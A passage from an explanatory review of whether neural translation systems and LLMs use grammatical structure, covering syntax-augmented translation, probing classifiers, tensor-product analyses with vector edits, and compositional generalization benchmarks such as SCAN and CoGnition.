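Grammar helped most when there was little training data. The dependency links of Bastings and colleagues raised the score by 8% with 227,000 sentence pairs and by less than 3% with 4.5 million. Aharoni and Goldberg's trees raised scores on both test sets for German, Russian and Czech when the training data was a small collection of news commentary. When Wang and colleagues tried the same method, it added 1.8 points with 6,500 Oromo pairs but lowered the score by half a point with 200,000 German pairs. A plausible explanation is that a parser learns from sentences that linguists analysed by hand, and so supplies knowledge that a network could otherwise get only from many more translations.

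Grammar also seems to help more when the two languages have very different word orders, though the evidence for this is thinner. The gains from English to Japanese are among the larger ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, grammatical tags added 1.3 points to translation from Japanese and 0.6 to translation from German, even though the Japanese system had twice as much data. This is consistent with how the syntax-based statistical systems performed on Chinese and German.

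When grammar made translation worse, it was usually because the system had to commit to a particular grammatical structure. Wang and colleagues' decoder must choose a piece of the tree before it has produced the words that belong there, and with dependency trees it scored below a plain network for two of the three languages. Parser errors are another likely cause. Bastings and colleagues had expected dependency links to help most in long sentences, where related words are far apart, but the gain was about the same at every length. They suggested that parsers make more mistakes on long sentences and that this cancelled the extra benefit. They also cited earlier work on statistical translation in which rigid syntactic constraints typically made systems worse.

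So the claim that symbolic compositionality is an obstacle is wrong as a general statement about neural translators. If networks had improved because they gave it up, as Hansen and colleagues thought, putting some of it back should have lowered scores, but in most of these experiments it raised them by a few points. A defender could answer that the symbols in all these systems only influence a network of vectors, whose output can still go against them, and that the claim was about systems that represent meaning in symbols throughout. That narrower claim may well be true, but then the problem is having to rely on a fixed analysis, as with the Grenoble rules for choosing between competing parses.

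The evidence supports the design claim well. In every comparison, the network without grammar performed nearly as well as the one with it, and more data often closed the remaining gap. The balanced-tree results also support it, since part of the apparent benefit of grammar came from shorter paths through the network.

Supporters of built-in structure can reply that nobody has tried the better methods at scale. This is largely true of the experiments described here. The largest used about eight million sentence pairs, half of them synthetic, while PaLM's training data happened to include more than 30 million. Most of the networks were also of a type that the Transformer has since replaced. A large modern system might therefore translate better with built-in grammar, but it does not need it, because systems without it already match professionals in several languages. The shrinking gains also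 suggest that any improvement at scale would be modest, at least in BLEU.

BLEU may be the wrong measure, though. Nearly all of these experiments relied on it, and an error such as "Ukraine had been warned" barely lowers the score. If grammar mainly prevents mistakes of that kind, a gain of half a point could understate the improvement in sentences where structure matters. Aharoni and Goldberg proposed checking this by measuring whether a system prefers a correct translation to a copy with one grammatical error.

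## Grammatical structure found inside neural networks

Adding grammar may have helped translation networks so little because they had already learned much of it from sentence pairs. If so, the absence claim, that good translation networks contain and use no linguistic structure, is false. Finding structure in a network's vectors is fairly easy, but showing that the network's output depends on it is harder, and the best evidence of that dependence dates from 2026.

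### How a probe works

The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a grammatical property from a network's vectors. Belinkov and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps:

1. Train a translation network in the ordinary way, on sentence pairs alone.
2. Run other sentences through the finished network and record the vector it computes for each word.
3. Train a small classifier to predict a grammatical label from those vectors, then test it on new sentences.

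The translation network stays fixed during the third step, so it cannot learn any grammar from the labels. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the vectors must contain information about the labels.

However, a good score means little if the word alone gives the answer away. Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, dealt with this by using labels from syntax trees. For each word, their probes predicted the part of speech and the labels of the three groups around the word, from the smallest outwards. Simplified trees give these labels for "lawyer":

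| Sentence | Smallest group | Next group | Third group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lawyer left | noun phrase | sentence | none |
| The doctor helped the lawyer | noun phrase | verb phrase | sentence |
| The doctor the lawyer helped left | noun phrase | clause | noun phrase |

"Lawyer" is a noun in all three sentences, so a classifier that sees only the word can get its part of speech right. But it also has to give the word the same label for the larger groups in every sentence, and some of those labels will be wrong. Chang and Rafferty used the best classifier of this kind as their baseline. It gives each word its most common label, which is right about 87% of the time for parts of speech. A probe that beats this baseline on the larger groups must be getting information about the rest of the sentence from the vector.

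### What probes found in translation networks

Chang, in *Emergence of Hierarchical Syntax in Neural Machine Translation*, describes an early experiment that Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight published in 2016. They probed the last vector of an encoder without attention, the kind of vector that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had called a "thought vector", and could predict from it whether the sentence was active or passive, its tense, and the order of its main phrases. For "On Tuesdays, the dogs play", that order is prepositional phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase. The vector evidently held an outline of the syntax but not its finer details.

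Belinkov and colleagues probed for more properties, in networks with attention and several layers. Their labels covered parts of speech, word forms (such as the case and number of a German noun), grammatical relations and relations of meaning. In "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", the labels mark "Obama" as the subject of "receives" and as the one receiving. Lower layers held more information about single words and their forms, and higher layers held more about word meanings and relations between distant words. This order roughly matches the left side of Vauquois's triangle, which goes up from words to syntax to semantics, although nobody had designed the networks that way.

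Networks that processed text letter by letter encoded word forms better, while those that used subword tokens encoded grammatical relations better.

Chang and Rafferty asked whether the target language makes a difference. They used about 11 million sentences from United Nations documents to train networks to translate English into Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They also trained a sixth network to reproduce its English input. Each encoder read from left to right, and the probes used its vector from just after it had read the word being probed.

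In all five real translation networks, the probes beat the baseline for each of the three surrounding groups but fell slightly below it for parts of speech. Chang attributes this shortfall to the baseline's use of the exact word, which the encoder's vector may not preserve precisely.

The copying network gives the best evidence that the syntax came from learning to translate. It copied sentences almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.9, but probes of its vectors were 15% to 30% less accurate than probes of the translation networks' vectors, and they did not consistently beat the baseline. All the networks had the same architecture, saw the same English sentences and were tested with the same kind of probe. Copying a sentence word by word requires no grammar, and the copying network seems to have learned little, whereas learning grammar apparently helps a network translate.

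Chang and Rafferty also trained a network of the same design directly on the tree labels, using about 160,000 labelled words. It predicted the surrounding groups less accurately than the probes on the translation networks, which were trained on the same labelled words. Training on millions of translated sentences had therefore given the encoders information about English syntax that the other network could not learn from the labelled words alone.

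The encoders did have clear weaknesses. Chang and Rafferty compared the 50 sentences on which the probes did best with the 50 on which they did worst, judging by the outermost of the three groups:

| | Best 50 | Worst 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 31% |
| Average length in words | 9.3 | 21.7 |
| Infinitives, such as "to eat" | 26 | 5 |
| Sentences with a negation | 13 | 4 |
| Sentences with an omitted "to be" or a phrase like "Grant, the star baker" | 0 | 16 |
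| Clauses whose introducing verb comes later, as in "…, said Alex" | 0 | 10 |

They concluded that the encoders depend on explicit cues such as "to" and "not". Sentence length cannot explain the whole pattern. The worst sentences were more than twice as long, which alone would make every construction more common in them, but infinitives and negations were more common in the short sentences. The last row reflects a limit of the design, because an encoder that reads from left to right has not yet processed "said Alex" when it encodes the words before it.

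"The doctor the lawyer helped left" has no such cue because it omits "whom". The encoders handled some clauses correctly without an introductory "that", but nearly all of these followed verbs that usually take a clause, such as "prove". The doctor sentence has no such verb before its clause, so these networks would probably have had trouble with it.

A conventional parser with an explicit grammar made different mistakes. It was 7% to 9% less accurate than the networks overall, but 9% more accurate than the probes on the 50 sentences where the probes did worst. Chang and Rafferty think this explains why adding grammar improved translation networks even though they had already learned some syntax. Their explanation is consistent with the gains being small, but nobody checked whether the gains came from the same kinds of sentence.

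### Similar syntax, very different translations

The five translation networks' BLEU scores ranged from 24.9 for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish, but their probe accuracies for the surrounding groups differed by less than 2%. The networks also succeeded and failed on the same labels and largely the same sentences. Chang concluded that neural translators "rely heavily on non-syntactic information".

The conclusion is plausible, since translating is mostly choosing the right words. But BLEU scores for different target languages are hard to compare, because they depend on how many forms each word has and how the text is split into words. The encoder also processes only the English sentence, so a network that analysed English equally well for Spanish and Chinese could still translate worse into Chinese, because the decoder has more to rearrange and fewer words that match one to one.

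The result therefore shows that a better translation score does not require the network to encode more English syntax. It leaves open whether the network uses the syntax it does encode. Chang also points out that all five target languages often or always put the subject before the verb and the object after it. An encoder trained to translate into Japanese or Korean, which put the verb last, might have learned something different.

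### Information that a network holds but may not use

The main objection to probing is that a probe can find information the network never uses. In their survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) treat this objection as the core of the case against structured representations in networks. They cite a 2021 study in which Ravichander and colleagues recovered a property from a network's vectors even when it had nothing to do with the network's task, or when it appeared in the input only as random noise.

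A probe might recover a sentence's syntax tree even if the translation network never represented it. In "The doctor the lawyer helped left", the six words and their order determine who helped whom, so any vector that preserves them also determines it. A powerful enough probe could work out the syntax tree from such a vector by itself. Its success would then show that the probe had learned to parse.

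In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving the probe, as a control, a task that it can solve only by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "doctor" might always be a 7 and "lawyer" always a 2, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If it does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the grammatical ones, its grammatical score is poor evidence about the network. Simple probes generally showed a larger gap between the two scores than probes with an extra layer of their own.

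Chang and Rafferty's probes had such a layer, with 500 units, so the concern applies to them. Results from the copying network partly address it, because the same probes could not recover the syntax from its vectors, even though those vectors preserved the sentence well enough to reproduce it almost perfectly. The translation networks must have encoded syntactic information in a form that was easier to extract.

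But even a perfectly controlled probe only detects information in the network's vectors. To show that the network uses this information, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the vectors to represent a different structure and check whether the output changes to match. This requires a precise idea of how a vector could represent structure.

### The binding problem

Many methods for studying networks assume that a vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts it represents. That works for recording which concepts are present. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dogs" is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

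$$(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)$$

and "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$(0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)$$

The two sums are the same, so it is impossible to tell from them who is chasing whom. Each sum is a bag of words that uses vectors instead of counts. A network has to link each word to its place in the sentence as well as record that the word is there, a difficulty cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

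McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked in modern networks for a solution that one of them, Paul Smolensky, had proposed by 1990. In a tensor product representation, each element of a structure (a filler, such as "cats") has a vector *f*, and each position (a role, such as "subject") has a vector *r*. The tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* multiplies every number in *f* by every number in *r* and arranges the results in a matrix. Let subject be (1, 0) and object be (0, 1), and put the numbers of the filler in rows and those of the role in columns. Then "cats chase dogs" is

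$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats}\,\otimes\,\text{subject}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs}\,\otimes\,\text{object}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "dogs chase cats" is

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs}\,\otimes\,\text{subject}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats}\,\otimes\,\text{object}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

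The two sentences now have different matrices, and their structure is easy to recover. Multiplying either matrix by the subject vector gives its first column, which is (1, 0), or "cats", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "dogs", for the second.

A real network stores a long list of numbers with no visible rows or columns. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow the matrix to be stretched, rotated and shifted:

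$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here *W* is a table of weights that turns the summed matrix into a vector of the length the network uses, and *b* is a fixed vector added to every result. The resulting numbers look meaningless to a person, but the differences between sentences are as regular as before.

### Replacing a network's vectors with the formula

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. The experimenter first decides what the fillers and roles might be, and a computer then adjusts *f*, *r*, *W* and *b* to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Next they replace the network's vector for a new input with the formula's vector. This is a harder test than probing, because the rest of the network will still give the right answer only if the formula has reproduced everything in the vector that matters for the task.

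They began with small networks that copied lists of up to six letters, reversed them, or took letters alternately from the two ends, turning Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. They tried four network designs on each of the three tasks. When they defined each letter's role by its position from both ends of the list, the output was still correct after they replaced the vectors more than 99% of the time in eleven of the twelve combinations, and 97.3% of the time in the other.

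Giving every letter the same role, as in a bag of words, worked poorly. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbouring letters also worked poorly, although that scheme had 729 possible roles to adjust and the successful scheme had 21. The formula therefore does not succeed just by having enough numbers to fit. The bag of words worked much better when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which does not depend on their original order. Like Chang and Rafferty's copying network, these networks mostly learned the structure that their task required.

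The next tests used seven LLMs, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", any of 80 occupations could be the subject or the object, so plausibility could not reveal which was which. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the whole sentence from the LLM's vector for the full stop. The network did this perfectly for every model and layer, even when they replaced that vector with one computed by the formula using the roles subject, verb and object.

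With more varied sentences, however, the formula worked better when the roles were positions in the word order than when they were positions in a syntax tree, even when the separate network had to produce a syntax tree instead of the sentence. The vector for the full stop seems to record mainly the words and their order. Grammar can be worked out from that record, but the record does not itself show how the words relate.

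The separate network also reconstructed sentences better from the formula's vectors than from the LLM's own. For the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of the varied sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the LLM's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the LLM follows the structure only approximately and that the formula gives a cleaner version. But the formula starts from the correct words and positions, so it may also restore information that the LLM's vectors had partly lost.

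### Replacing and editing the vectors of a working language model

For the main experiment, McCoy and colleagues used GPT-OSS itself and judged the formula by the model's own answers. Three of the six tasks were about language:

| Task | Sentence given to the model | What the model must work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make it passive | The swimmer who the polite politician advised avoided the accountant | who did the avoiding |
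| Put it in the present tense | The detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the spy | that "recognizes" goes with "detective", not the nearer "astronauts" |
| Make it a question | The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician | that "would" moves to the front, not the earlier "will" |

GPT-OSS did the passive task correctly 94% of the time and the other two more than 96% of the time. McCoy and colleagues then replaced its vectors for every word of the sentence, in all 25 layers, with ones from the formula, in which each role was a position such as "adjective of the object". The formula worked better when they also assumed that each word's vector contains information about all the earlier words. With this assumption, accuracy fell by at most 2.36% across all six tasks, with the largest drop in arithmetic.

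Roles based on word order did nearly as well on the language tasks, so this result alone cannot show that the model represents grammar. The edits give better evidence. If a vector is a sum of word–role pairs, an experimenter can move a word by subtracting one pair and adding another. To move "clever" in "The doctor helped the clever lawyer", the change to each affected vector *v* is:

$$v' = v - W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}})$$

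The prompt stays the same, but if the model relies on this structure, its present-tense answer should now be "The clever doctor helps the lawyer".

Edits that moved an adjective from the object to the subject gave the intended answer 98% of the time. McCoy and colleagues also moved whole phrases. Moving a clause such as "who helped the spy" to another noun worked 96% of the time, even when the verb in the clause had to change from singular to plural to match its new noun. The average success rate was 90% across 31 types of edit in all six tasks.

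An edit could still succeed by moving a word to a different place in the word order, without involving grammar. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues found pairs of sentences in which the same change of position is a different change of grammar. In both of these, "popular" moves from fifth word to eighth:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian". The adjective moves from a phrase inside the subject to the object.
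- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian". The adjective moves from the object to a phrase that modifies the object.

If the model tracked only word order, the edit calculated for one sentence should work equally well on the other. It mostly did not:

| Phrase in the sentence | Success with the sentence's own edit | Success with the other sentence's edit |
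| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrase, such as "behind the tutor" | 94–100% | 0–7% |
| Relative clause, such as "who the professor stops" | 98–100% | 0–61% |

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that linguistic structure is absent, because the model's answer depended on grammatical position rather than word order. The result for relative clauses is less clear. An edit for the wrong grammatical position sometimes worked there, in one case 61% of the time, which suggests the model's representation mixes grammar with word order.

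The edits also showed that information about structure is spread across the vectors of several words. Changing a word's own vectors was nearly enough to replace it with another word, but to move a word to a different role, McCoy and colleagues also had to change the vectors of the later words.

### Combinations the formula had not seen

A network could pass all these tests without any general way of combining words and roles. It might have one vector for "scientist as subject" and an unrelated one for "scientist as object", and the formula could learn each pair separately. Such a network would have memorised a long list of items and would lack the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

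To check, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula again without certain pairs of words and roles. The examples might include "scientist" as an object and other nouns as subjects, but never "scientist" as a subject. They then used the formula to predict the missing combination from the vectors for "scientist" and the subject role. The prediction can match the network's vector only if the network combines words and roles regularly. They confirmed this on two artificial networks whose workings they knew. The method succeeded with the one that combined words and roles regularly and failed completely with the one that stored each pair separately.

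A network with no regular method can do no better than guess which missing word belongs in which empty place. Such a guess is right one time in *n*! for *n* missing pairs, or 50% of the time for two. In the runs used to tune the method, with two missing pairs, GPT-OSS answered correctly 100% of the time on all three language tasks and 43% of the time on arithmetic. In the final tests, accuracy on every task except arithmetic was well above the guessing rate when several pairs were missing.

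GPT-OSS had probably seen these words in all these roles during training, since McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the formula. The result is therefore about how the model represents familiar combinations, not whether a network can handle new ones.

### What the method assumes

DISCOVER can test only the roles that an experimenter thinks of. For the language tasks, McCoy and colleagues wrote a program that gave each word its grammatical position, because they wanted to know how a network represents structure when it was clear what the structure should be. But the network might divide sentences up differently, and a version of DISCOVER that finds its own roles exists only for smaller problems.

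The formula may also contain more information than the network does. If a network records only each letter's distance from the start of a list, a formula that also records the distance from the end will still match it perfectly. A successful replacement therefore shows that the formula includes what the network needs, but not which parts of the formula are unnecessary. The edits are less exposed to this problem, because changing information that the network does not use should not change its answer.

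McCoy and colleagues used sentences from small artificial grammars with a limited vocabulary, and they did not test translation. Their task closest to translation was making a sentence passive, which requires the model to rearrange the words without changing who did what. The experiments show that an LLM can contain and use grammatical structure in a task similar to translation, but they are only indirect evidence about how it translates.

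McCoy and colleagues think that networks approximate symbolic structure. Because only 90% of the edits to GPT-OSS succeeded, they do not conclude that it contains an ordinary symbol system. They think the deviations may be noise or may help with the parts of language that do not follow strict rules. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton could accept much of this, because the model has no written formulas or separate rules of inference. But it does have something that works like a set of words tied to grammatical positions, which is more than their 2015 remark suggested.

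### Less tidy results

Vegner and colleagues describe the evidence for systematic representations as mixed. As supporting evidence, they cite Feng and Steinhardt (2024), who found vectors that LLMs use to link items in a text. But the relations in that experiment made sense in only one direction, so a model could pair the items correctly without representing which one is the subject. This makes it weaker evidence than the experiment with 80 interchangeable occupations.

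By contrast, Aljaafari and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models do not build words and phrases systematically from their tokens, but spread the information over many attention heads and layers. This conflicts less with McCoy and colleagues' results than it seems to, since a tensor product also spreads each word–role pair over many numbers, and moving a word required changes to several vectors. But the tensor product formula describes only the finished vectors, and the process that produces them could be much messier.

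In a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, a Transformer learned a task whose examples combined a few hidden factors. A probe could recover the factors from the network's vectors, and the network did well on problems like those in training. It failed on unfamiliar combinations, although its vectors still contained the information, and succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received the recovered factors directly. The result illustrates the objection that a network may not use the information a probe finds. Even genuine structure in a network may therefore be useful only in a limited range of cases.

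Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer on turn-by-turn descriptions of taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, yet the street map implied by its predictions contained roads that do not exist. When the researchers forced it to take detours, the share of valid routes fell sharply. McCoy and colleagues' edits show that GPT-OSS's grammar is more coherent than that map, at least for short sentences of familiar types. For a translation model, the closest equivalent to a detour is a sentence that combines familiar words in a way its training text never did.

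## Whether translation systems handle new combinations of known words

Most sentences occur only once, even in a very large collection of text, so a system that translates well must handle sentences that were not in its training data. This ability is limited evidence of how the system combines words, because a new sentence can consist almost entirely of word sequences from the training data. Older phrase-based systems also translated new sentences, by joining stored phrases. A test of compositional generalization must therefore use combinations of known words that were not in the training data.

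### How researchers withhold a combination

Researchers test a network on new combinations of words by removing those combinations from its training data. They check that every word in the test still appears in training often enough for the network to learn it. For example, they might train a network on "red cars" and "blue balls" and then test it on "red balls".

The difficulty depends on what they remove. In 1994 Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues use to classify current tests:

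| Level | Training includes | The learner must also handle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | "dogs chase cats", "cats chase birds", "birds chase dogs" | "cats chase dogs", with each word in a position it has had before |
| Quasi | the same, plus other sentences with a clause inside, such as "Mary says that birds sing" | "Mary says that cats chase dogs" |
| Strong | "dogs chase ferrets", with "ferrets" only ever as an object | "ferrets chase dogs", alone or inside a clause |

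In a training set of millions of sentence pairs, nearly every common word appears as both subject and object, in main clauses and embedded ones. Ordinary translation therefore mostly requires weak systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of words when each word is in a grammatical position it occupied in training. A network could match professional translators on news articles and still fail whenever a word appears in a position that is new for it.

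Vegner and colleagues also separate systematic behaviour from systematic representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but nearly all the tests measure behaviour. A network can pass a badly designed test by a shortcut that involves no structured representations, or fail a good test because a later part of the network does not use the structured representations it has. Vegner and colleagues compare such a failure to that of a young child who does not search for a hidden toy, perhaps from lack of interest, but may still know that it exists.

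### Commands with a missing verb

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, ran the experiment that revived this debate for modern networks. They invented a task called SCAN, in which a network translates simple English commands into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, four times over. With 13 words, the grammar produces 20,910 commands, and every one follows rules such as

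$$\text{translate}(x \text{ twice}) = \text{translate}(x)\ \text{translate}(x)$$

Anyone who has learned this rule from "walk twice" and "run twice" can carry out "jump twice" as soon as they know what "jump" means. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent network, the type that translation systems used before the Transformer, and withheld different commands from training:

| Commands withheld from training | Best accuracy on them |
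| --- | --- |
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", which appears only alone | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", which appears only alone | 1.2% |

The networks did well on the random split. After training on only 4% of the commands, one of them got about 93% of the rest right. But the tests in the last two rows, which look alike, gave opposite results. The network had practice in combining the action of turning left, because it also occurred in the answers to other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas the action of jumping occurred only as the answer to "jump".

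Lake and Baroni then added a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, accuracy on the others rose to 38%, and with 32 it reached 88%, whereas a learner that had found the rule would have needed no such examples. Even the successful networks made odd mistakes. One correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

In a follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) addressed the objection that a network has little basis for treating "jump" like "walk" if it has seen "jump" only in isolation. They tested new combinations, such as "jump around right", of words the networks had already seen in other combinations. The networks generalised considerably but still did not learn the rules. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), but their errors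 were also unsystematic.

A good score on SCAN is weak evidence that a network has systematic representations, and a bad one may partly reflect poor tuning. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that well-tuned networks with attention generalised to some extent, and that simpler networks, some of which had no access to their own previous output, did better still. In SCAN a network can often choose the next action from the command alone, but a translation system can rarely choose the next word from the source sentence alone.

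### A made-up adjective in French

Lake and Baroni's last experiment was a small test on real translation. They trained a recurrent network with attention on 10,000 short English–French sentence pairs that began with phrases such as "I am" or "they are". They added 1,000 copies of one pair containing an invented adjective, "I am daxy" and *je suis daxiste*. Then they tested the network on eight other sentences, including "you are daxy", "he is not daxy" and "I am very daxy".

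The network translated one of the eight sentences correctly, "he is daxy". With "tired" in place of "daxy", it translated all eight correctly, although only one of them was in its training data, so the constructions themselves were not the problem. The difference was that "tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions and "daxy" in one.

This result is worse on Hadley's scale than the one for "jump". In "you are daxy" the adjective follows the verb, as it did in training, so even weak systematicity should have been enough. But the experiment has only eight test sentences and a tiny training set. Repeating one fixed sentence 1,000 times also rewards a network for memorizing it whole, since nothing in the repeated pair shows which part of *je suis daxiste* corresponds to "daxy". The result shows that a network that translates acceptably can fail badly on a trivial combination, but not how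 often large systems fail.

### New phrases in ordinary sentences

Li, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*, measured this on a larger scale with a dataset called CoGnition. They took English sentences from a collection of short everyday stories and kept only those that had up to 20 words and used only the 2,000 most frequent words. This removed the usual difficulties, such as rare words, metaphors and complicated sentences, and left the combination of words as the main one. Translators then corrected Chinese machine translations of all 216,246 sentences.

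They built the test phrases, or compounds, from a short list of parts:

1. They chose common determiners, nouns, adjectives, verbs, prepositions and three modifiers, "he liked", "at the store" and "on the floor".
2. They combined these in 12 patterns, for example determiner, adjective, noun and modifier, which gives "every smart lawyer at the store".
3. They kept 2,160 compounds, of which fewer than 1% occurred in the training data.
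4. They put each compound into five sentence frames taken from training sentences, which made 10,800 test sentences.

Li and colleagues trained a standard Transformer on the stories, and professional translators judged only whether it had translated the compound correctly. The model mistranslated the compound in 27% of the sentences. It mistranslated 62% of the 2,160 compounds in at least one of their five sentences.

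The gap between these figures shows that the surrounding sentence matters. If the network could either translate a compound or not, regardless of the sentence, both error rates would be 27%. If errors fell at random, with the same chance in every sentence, about 80% of the compounds would fail at least once. The actual share is between the two, so whether the network translated "the smart lawyer" correctly depended partly on the phrase and partly on unrelated words around it.

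Longer compounds were harder:

| Parts in the compound | Example | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | "the waiter" | 4.5% |
| 3 | "the smart lawyer" | 13.7% |
| 5 | "taking every special chair he liked" | 36.6% |

Length was only one cause of the errors. Adding an adjective raised the error rate by less than 3 percentage points on average, but compounds with a modifier such as "he liked" had an error rate almost 20 points higher than those without. English drops "whom" in "the doctor he liked", as it does in "The doctor the lawyer helped left". Chinese puts the clause before the noun, so the network has to link "he liked" to "the doctor" and move it. Li and colleagues found many translations that kept the English order or lost the link between the noun and its modifier. The frequency of the individual words in training made no clear difference, so the problem was in combining them.

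Much of this did not show up in the BLEU scores. The network scored a seemingly excellent 69.6 on a random sample of story sentences and 48.7 on the sentences with new compounds. In one of the latter, a person got sick from eating "all of the peanut butter on the ball". The network's translation put the peanut butter on the field but still scored 61.4.

CoGnition is small for a translation dataset, and its sentences can be strange, which may itself cause errors. But commercial systems of the time made the same kind of error. In January 2021 a popular web translator correctly translated "James breaks his promise" into Chinese, but turned "Taylor breaks his promise" into a sentence that means Taylor keeps his promise.

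### Changing one word in a translation system trained on real text

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, objected that tests like SCAN assume a kind of compositionality that language does not have. The value of 2 × 3 is the same wherever it appears in arithmetic, but the right translation of "dates" in "She hated bananas and she liked dates" depends on the earlier word "bananas". They therefore tested Transformers trained on unaltered text, and asked whether the networks were compositional and whether they should have been.

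They trained five English–Dutch systems on each of three datasets, which had 1 million, 8.6 million and 69 million sentence pairs. They could not withhold combinations from so much natural text, so they measured consistency, meaning whether the rest of a translation stays the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes.

Their test of systematicity made two kinds of change. One replaced a single noun, for instance "king" in "The poet criticises the king", and counted the translation as consistent if only one word of the Dutch changed, apart from the choice between the two Dutch words for "the". The other joined two sentences with "and", changed the one before "and", and checked whether the translation of the one after it stayed the same. A test of substitutivity swapped British words for American ones, such as "doughnut" for "donut" or "aubergine" for "eggplant", which should leave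 a Dutch translation unchanged. These are some of the results:

| Change to the input | 1 million pairs | 8.6 million pairs | 69 million pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One noun in the subject of a simple sentence | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| One noun before "and", with a natural sentence after it | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| The whole sentence before "and", with a natural sentence after it | 25% | 39% | 47% |
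| British for American word in a natural sentence | 37% | 52% | 63% |

These percentages are low. Even the systems trained on 69 million sentence pairs translated a natural sentence differently more than a quarter of the time when one noun changed in the sentence before it. For example, "doughnut" in "The child admires the king that eats the doughnut" was occasionally translated as *ezel*, Dutch for "donkey".

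Dankers and colleagues examined a large sample of the inconsistent translations by hand. In the systematicity test, 40% of the changes were errors in one of the two versions, 38% were harmless rephrasings, 16% reflected a real ambiguity in the English, and 6% were differences in punctuation or similar details. At that rate, the best systems would have made an error in roughly one in ten pairs when a noun before "and" changed. The true figure is probably lower, because errors made up a smaller share of the changes in systems trained on more data.

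More data made the systems more consistent in most of the tests. This supports the design claim, since the larger systems had nothing built in that the smaller ones lacked. Dankers and colleagues still call the result unfavourable, because compositionality is supposed to explain how people learn so much from so few examples, and these networks needed tens of millions of examples to become moderately compositional. Languages with little training text would benefit most from compositional translation, but their systems are the least compositional.

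### Idioms, where combining the parts is a mistake

"The old man kicked the bucket" is normally about a death, and a translator who renders "kick", "the" and "bucket" one by one will produce nonsense. In "The child kicked the bucket off the pavement", the same three words are about a bucket and need a literal translation. Only the context shows which treatment is right. A system that always built its translation from the parts would therefore translate badly, and this was one of the weaknesses of rigid rule-based systems.

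Dankers and colleagues tested 20 idioms that each occurred at least 200 times in the training data. They used a keyword to detect literal translations. The correct Dutch for "by heart" is *uit het hoofd* ("from the head"), so *hart* in the output usually means that the system translated the idiom literally.

Dankers and colleagues checked the systems repeatedly during training and found three phases. Early on, the output consisted mostly of frequent Dutch words and had little to do with the idiom. Literal translations then became very common, and the systems trained on the full data translated "out of the blue" literally in up to 95% of natural sentences. In the last phase, the systems learned the idiomatic translation, and did so better with more data. However, when the researchers surrounded an idiom with ten random words, even the finished systems translated nearly all idioms literally.

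The middle phase is evidence against the absence claim. A system that only matched whole phrases to whole phrases would not be expected to produce a Dutch expression that nobody uses. The system must have applied a general way of combining translated words to a phrase that is an exception to it. Children do something similar when they say "goed" for "went".

So the English–Dutch systems let distant words affect translations that did not depend on them, and translated word by word when they should have considered the whole phrase. They had no reliable way to tell which treatment a phrase needed. Tests that withhold combinations in an artificial language like SCAN cannot reveal this weakness, because the compositional answer is always right in such a language.

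### Practising how to learn new words

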